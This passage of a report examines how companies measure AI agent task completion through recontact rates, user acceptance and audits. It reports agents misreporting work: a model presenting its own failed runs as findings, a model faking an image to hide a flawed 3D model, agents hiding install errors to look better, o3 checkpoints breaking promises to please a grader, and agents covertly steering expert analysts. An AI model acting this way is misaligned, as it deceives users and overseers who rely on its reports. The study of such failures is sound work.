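A 90-day window suits tax problems, which can take weeks to surface. Taxpayers also can't switch to a rival tax agency, so that can't explain why they don't return. But the count covers only calls and visits, so a taxpayer who complains by letter still counts as a first touch resolution. A taxpayer whose call drops and who never tries again also counts as one. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the IRS concedes that it can't reliably tell whether the caller, the employee or a technical fault ended a call.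 The survey is unlikely to fill this gap, because its response rate was about 1.9% and the Taxpayer Advocate Service says it misses some unsuccessful calls in particular.

### Klarna's drop in repeat inquiries

The best-known claim of this kind for an AI assistant comes from Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. According to the version of the announcement on OpenAI's website, the assistant was more accurate than human agents at resolving errands, "leading to a 25% drop in repeat inquiries". Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

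Better answers would reduce repeat inquiries, but TechRadar suggested at the time that the drop may also have been partly due to some people not wanting to deal with a chatbot again. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 customers have an unsolved problem both before and after the change. If 200 of them used to come back and 150 do now, repeat inquiries have fallen by 25% even though the company has solved no more problems.

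Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Klarna did not say in the announcement how long it had waited for customers to return. The assistant had been live for only a month, so many customers who would discover a mistake on their next monthly statement had not yet received that statement.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost in organising customer service and had ended up with "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. But Klarna had taken on only two freelance agents, in a pilot, and a spokesperson said it was still "AI-first". Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles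 By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski still expected the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000, largely because of AI.

This shows that a company can report a large fall in repeat inquiries and, a year later, be unhappy with the quality of its service. It does not disprove the 25% figure, which Siemiatkowski's remarks did not address.

A test at the technology company T-Tech gives firmer evidence that an AI agent can reduce repeat contacts by helping people. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compared a new agent with an older scripted bot on questions about a referral programme. The test assigned customers at random, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

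| Measure | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The last row matters most because professional assessors read samples of the conversations, and their judgement did not depend on whether the customer returned. If repeat contacts had fallen only because people gave up, there would be no reason to expect errors to fall too.

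The table also shows why the researchers tracked repeat contact separately. If the first two percentages cover the same conversations, they total 109.7% for the new agent, so at least 9.7% of its conversations closed without a human but were followed by another contact within two days. Some of those customers may have had a new question.

### Customers who come back through another channel

Recontact means that a customer returns about the same problem, whether in the same conversation or through another channel. Support software often detects only the first kind because it stores each conversation as a separate record. If a customer emails or calls after a chat, the company creates a second record, and the first stays marked "resolved". Unless someone matches the two records by customer, the company counts one success and one new problem.

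In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026), a Fin customer, asked Intercom to count people who open a new conversation within a chosen time after an assumed resolution. Osmundsen pointed out that even a person who confirms a resolution may later find that the answer was wrong. Intercom marked the request as released the following month.

Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* now lists a recontact rate for 24, 48 and 72 hours. Fin counts new conversations from customers who recently had one resolved, then divides by all conversations in the period, so the rate is easy to mistake for the share of resolutions followed by a new conversation. Suppose a business has 1,000 conversations, 400 of them end in a resolution, and 60 of those 400 customers start another conversation the next day. The recontact rate is 6%, although 15% of the resolutions were followed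 by a new conversation. The rate also includes new conversations about unrelated topics.

Intercom's reports can't count emails or calls that go through another company's system. In August 2026, a user of Intercom's forum called evidueMaker, who was thinking of building a product to measure these contacts, asked whether anyone had matched Fin's resolutions against other channels. evidueMaker also asked whether the share of customers who came back that way was nearer 2% or 20%. Nobody in the discussion had a figure. One participant had seen customers abandon Fin, return through another channel and immediately ask for a person.

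Another participant outlined how to match the records. The business exports Fin's resolved conversations and every contact from its email and phone systems, puts addresses and phone numbers into one format, and checks whether the same customer appears again within 72 hours and within seven days. Someone then reads a sample of the matches to separate old problems from new ones. This can miss a customer who writes from a personal address and then phones from work.

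### The same customers, two resolution rates

Suppose 1,000 customers bring a problem to an AI agent in chat, and 320 of them contact the company again about the same problem within 14 days.

| Where they return | Within 24 hours | Days 2 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 120 | 40 |
| New chat, email or phone | 50 | 110 |

If the company counts everyone who does not return as resolved, its rate depends on how long it waits and where it looks.

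| Window | Same conversation only | All channels |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 88% | 83% |
| 14 days | 84% | 68% |

Waiting longer lowers the rate by four points, and checking other channels lowers it by five. Doing both lowers it by 20 points, because most customers who return late use a different channel. A company that tried each change separately might conclude that neither was worth making.

Even the lowest figure is too high if some of the 680 absent customers still have the problem. If 50 have given up, 15 have left the company and 25 don't yet know that their answer was wrong, the agent has solved the problem for 590 people, or 59%. Extending the window will not identify the 65 who have given up or left.

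Counting too many contacts as returns lowers the rate. If 60 of the 590 satisfied customers get in touch about something else, and the software treats every contact as a failure, the 14-day rate drops from 68% to 62%. That is closer to 59%, but only because the software has misclassified 60 successes.

The longer window also delays the result by two weeks, which is awkward for a team that changes its agent every few days. The team can use the 24-hour rate as an early warning and correct it later, as long as it compares versions over the same window.

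### Voice assistants and repeated requests

Users of a voice assistant often learn within seconds that something has gone wrong. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) gives the example of Amazon's Alexa hearing "play maj and dragons" and replying that it can't find the band. Some customers then say "play imagine dragons" more clearly, and Alexa can learn from the correction. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists rephrasing, interrupting the assistant, cancelling a request and abandoning a conversation as signs of dissatisfaction.

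A rephrased request is better evidence of failure than silence is of success, because the user has heard the response and rejected it. But some users give up instead of rephrasing. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) recorded 632 errors among older people using Alexa at home for a month. Users tried to recover from 65% of them. A system that relied only on those attempts to detect errors or learn from them would have missed the other 220 or so.

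### When coming back is the success

Other companies hope users will return. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose developers measured the share of users who came back within the same week or seven days. They also counted a follow-up question as a sign of engagement, whereas a follow-up question to Fin means the issue is not resolved.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for" than about clicks or time spent. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. These two aims resemble the Bing team's preference for many short sessions. Returns are easy to count, but OpenAI does not explain how it finds out whether people did what they came for.

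The same behaviour can therefore raise one product's success rate and lower another's.

| What the user does | Where it counts in the product's favour | Where it counts against the product |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves after an answer | Fin | Amazon's TRACE |
| Asks a follow-up question | The shopping assistant | Fin |
| Returns within days | ChatGPT, the shopping assistant | T-Tech's support agent |
| Repeats a request | Usage counts for older adults' voice assistants | Alexa |

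*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes Amazon's system for finding faults in the instructions and documents that an AI agent relies on. It classes an abandoned session, like a thumbs-down, as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction. The system looks for the cause and recommends a fix, which a person reviews. If the user actually left satisfied, the mistake leads to some unnecessary checking. Fin assumes the opposite, so it can count an unfinished task as complete and charge for it.

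Whether a designer treats a user's absence as success or failure depends on an assumption about why people use the product. Support teams assume that a customer came because something went wrong and would rather not come again. OpenAI assumes that people have a steady supply of tasks and will bring more of them to a tool that helps, and eventually pay for it. Each assumption is reasonable for its product, but it won't hold for every user. A bank's customer may return to the chatbot with a new question because the last answer was good.

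ChatGPT users may return because the last answer was bad. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula on Monday and comes back on Tuesday to fix a wrong total has used ChatGPT on two days instead of one. Better performance can also reduce visits. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT's agent can book an appointment or summarise an inbox while the user is elsewhere, so a person who delegates more work may open the app less often.

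## When errors in acceptance average out and when they do not

One person's response is weak evidence that a task is complete, because people stay away, come back or press a button for many reasons. A company with millions of users can argue that these errors average out when it compares versions of its system. Some users accept bad work and others reject good work, but if these mistakes are unrelated to which version the users got, the version that completes more tasks should still have the higher acceptance rate. User responses also cover far more tasks than any team of experts could review.

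The argument works for random errors. Suppose system A completes 70% of its tasks and system B completes 60%, and users misjudge 20% of all tasks at random. They then accept 80% of the completed tasks and 20% of the failures:

$$\text{A: } 0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.62$$

$$\text{B: } 0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.56$$

A is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from ten points to six. Both acceptance rates are too low because each system completes more tasks than it fails, so users have more chances to reject good work than to accept bad work. A company that knew the error rate could recover A's true rate of 70% by calculating (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60. METR made a similar correction for maintainers who rejected patches that their projects had already merged.

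Now suppose that B's failures are harder to spot, and users accept 60% of them:

$$\text{B: } 0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.72$$

B now leads by ten points, although it completes ten points fewer tasks. With 100 tasks per system, the margin of error on that lead is about 13 points, so a careful engineer would not draw a conclusion. Testing each system on a million tasks would shrink the margin to about 0.1 points, and the engineer would confidently choose the worse system. B would overtake A if users accepted more than 35% of its failures.

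A bias that affects both systems equally distorts the comparison less. If users accept 60% of A's failures too, A scores 74% and stays two points ahead. So a comparison can still identify the better system when users are careless, provided they are about equally careless with both. That is plausible when the two systems produce work that looks much the same, but less plausible when one of them writes more confident reports, hides its errors or keeps people waiting until they leave. How often users accept a failure depends partly on what the failure looks like, and the system can change that, as it did for the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Adding more users doesn't correct the error if none of them can see the payment system.

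### A theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what a system learns from people who can't observe everything it does. In its model, a person compares two recordings of an agent at work but sees only part of each, such as a log file. The person forms a belief about what probably happened and chooses between the recordings. The choice is noisy, but the person picks the recording that seems better more reliably when the difference in estimated value is larger. The training process then treats these choices as if the person had seen everything.

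With unlimited comparisons, the noise in the choices averages out, as the defence of acceptance signals predicts. The person's mistaken beliefs remain. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $o(s)$ is the part the person sees, the training process learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s'),$$

where $B(s' \mid o(s))$ is the probability the person gives to $s'$ being what really happened. The system learns to maximise this apparent value instead of the true one.

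Sometimes the behaviour that looks best is also the best. Lang and colleagues prove that when it isn't, the trained system must have at least one of two faults, compared with a system that maximises true value. In deceptive inflation, the person overestimates the system's work by more, and the work looks better overall. In overjustification, the person underestimates the work by less, but the work is worse because the system spent effort on making a good impression.

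The average difference between apparent and true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained system looks better than the ideal one but is actually worse, so its average difference must be larger. That requires a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the person and doesn't imply that the system intended it.

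In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for Nvidia chips, and can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without that command. But if it fails with the errors suppressed, the log contains nothing about CUDA, so the person can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried.

In an example with invented values, the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −6, a hidden failure −8 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. The person thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation failed when the log is blank.

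| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 1 | 4.6 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. This would change only if the person thought that more than 75% of blank logs concealed a failure.

Greater suspicion can instead lead the agent to report too much. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python package, which appears in the log only if something goes wrong. A suspicious person takes its absence to mean that the agent didn't install it. The agent learns to print a long, detailed log, which the person dislikes reading but prefers to uncertainty. A company that warns its users to trust the agent less might therefore get fewer hidden errors but more padding. Lang and colleagues ran both examples in small simulations with an artificial evaluator,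 and the agents changed behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

A developer who knew what the person saw and believed could try to correct for it. In four simulated cases where ordinary training had gone wrong, this correction led to the best action in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth because the log of a successful installation is the same whether or not errors are suppressed, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the person would mind the suppression.

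The theorem doesn't measure how large the harm is in a real product. It concerns a system trained perfectly on unlimited comparisons from one person whose beliefs never change. Real users learn from experience, and Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaved would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing its work. Companies also combine users' feedback with tests and other rewards. However, Lang and colleagues leave out a case that could make the harm worse. They assume that the agent can influence what the person sees only through what it does, but a support agent also writes the message that tells the customer whether the refund went through.

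### Do people check less as agents improve?

Users might get better at spotting failures with practice, or they might stop looking. Anthropic published a study of this in February 2026, using data from its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for all of them. Blockchain News reports that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

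In Anthropic's interpretation, given in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, people stop reviewing each action and step in when needed. The rise in interruptions is some evidence that they don't simply stop paying attention. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also have little to do with trust. According to the study's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some users may just be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product.

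The study doesn't show how many faults either group missed. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the tool, and may have differed from other users from the start. According to jc-aiwiki, the median turn was also brief, at about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better agent. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always catches a failure. If the agent fails at 30 of every 100 tasks, the user finds one failure per 33 minutes of checking, on average. If it fails at two of every 100, finding one takes more than eight hours. Inc. Russia cites a professor at Drexel University who calls checking less a hidden risk of the technology, because after months of reliable work, an employee learns that checking rarely changes the result.

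The user may still be better off. A user who accepts 40% of 30 failures ends up with 12 false completions, while one who accepts everything from a version that fails only twice ends up with two. But a user who accepts everything produces a 100% acceptance rate whether a version fails at two tasks or five, so the rate is useless for comparing versions.

The amount of work to check is also growing. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working more than six times as many hours as human staff on comparable tasks. The company's report calls human attention the new bottleneck. Anthropic says it has seen no sign that its code quality is falling, but acknowledges that more code doesn't guarantee better code.

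### Models that side with the grader

A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could make users' errors worse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The tendency is hard to detect because pursuing a high score and pursuing what the developers intended lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

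The researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership valued honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because the model might have recognised a test and chosen whatever it thought the testers wanted.

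Each copy then faced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version kept its promise most of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so testing its honesty under that condition would have been reassuring. The tendency also rose on a set of coding tasks where the only conflict was over style, such as which quotation marks to use.

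These versions had no safety training, so the results don't directly describe the o3 that people used. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the tasks they tested. Their grader was an automatic program, and users were among the parties whose wishes conflicted with it. If a company makes acceptance the reward, the user's click becomes part of the grade. A model with the same tendency would then act to get the click, which would mean doing the task properly only where the user could tell the difference. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a model would do this.

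### Auditing a random sample

A company can find out how often acceptance is wrong by checking a small number of tasks more thoroughly. It draws one random sample from the tasks users accepted and another from those they rejected. Auditors then check each task by a slower method, such as running the code or looking up the payment, without knowing which version of the system did the work or how the user responded. If $r$ is the acceptance rate, $p$ the share of accepted tasks that the auditors find complete and $q$ the same share for rejected tasks, the estimated completion rate is

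$$c = rp + (1-r)q.$$

Suppose users accept 75% of tasks, and auditors find that 336 of 400 accepted tasks are complete, or 84%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{400}} \approx 0.036,$$

so the true share is probably between about 80% and 88%. The margin is practically the same whether the company has ten thousand accepted tasks or ten million. Cutting it in half would take 1,600 audits.

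The auditors also check 100 rejected tasks and find 28 complete. The estimated completion rate for all tasks is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Without the second sample, the company would know only that the rate was between 63% and 88%, ignoring sampling error, because the rejected tasks could all be failures or all be complete. The two samples also show that users accept 90% of completed tasks and 40% of failures.

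The same procedure corrects the comparison between A and B, in which two million acceptance signals had put B ahead. Auditors would find that about 90% of A's accepted tasks were complete, compared with 67% of B's. If they checked 400 accepted and 100 rejected tasks from each system, they would estimate that A was ahead by ten points, with a margin of error of about six points.

At 20 minutes each, those 1,000 audits would take more than 330 hours. A large company could do that occasionally, but not for every version of a model that changes several times a day. A practical compromise is to track acceptance daily and repeat the audit monthly or after a major change. If the acceptance rate rises while the share of accepted tasks that are complete falls, users are probably missing more failures.

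Random samples often miss rare disasters. If 400 audits turn up no leaked customer data, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 cases in a million accepted tasks. A company should therefore audit a larger share of high-stakes tasks, such as big refunds, and weight the results so that those tasks don't distort the overall estimate. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. That would improve the reward, but a system trained on the auditors' verdicts could also learn what the auditors overlook, so the company should keep some audits out of training.

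### What expert checking finds

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried expert checking on its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, in October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human employees.

The two leading models met 65% of these requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a 65% score still means a failed task. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who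 read only the write-up could easily have mistaken this for a real result and accepted the work.

In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's tasks were not a random sample of anyone's accepted work, so a company can't use the scores to correct its acceptance rate. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that job.

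Replacing the experts with a model would save money, but it can bring back the original problem. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. When its developers tried AI judges, the judges ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. Applying the same correction to every score would not work well, because the size of the error differs between models.

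### Auditors make mistakes too

Auditors make mistakes too, but they don't have to be perfect as long as the company can estimate their error rate and the system can't easily influence it. The company can estimate the rate by mixing in tasks whose outcome it already knows, including some deliberate failures, and counting how many the auditors get wrong.

Errors that auditors share with users are more serious. Of the 400 accepted tasks in the sample, 64 were false completions. If the auditors had read the same confident messages as the users and missed half of the false completions, they would have reported that 92% of accepted tasks were complete instead of 84%. Having two auditors check each task wouldn't help if both missed the same false completions.

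Expertise alone may not prevent this. In an experiment at Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts use Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts made four decisions about method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers had secretly told each agent to argue for a randomly chosen one. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without influence. Those who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation, but only 15% credited the agent.

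The analysts were not necessarily making mistakes. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, every option was defensible, and following a good argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation than on the choices of method. But the result gives auditors a good reason to reach a verdict from the records before they read the agent's account of its work.

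Auditors can have other advantages over the user. They can spend an hour on an answer instead of the three minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed, and an auditor who specializes in security can look for flaws that most programmers never check for. Auditors can also wait a month to see whether a promised refund arrived.

Even an expert with plenty of time needs access to more than the finished work. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that AI agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. A reviewer can check that a reported analysis is valid, but often can't tell whether the agent ran many others and kept the one that gave the preferred answer. To find out, the reviewer needs a record of every analysis the agent ran.
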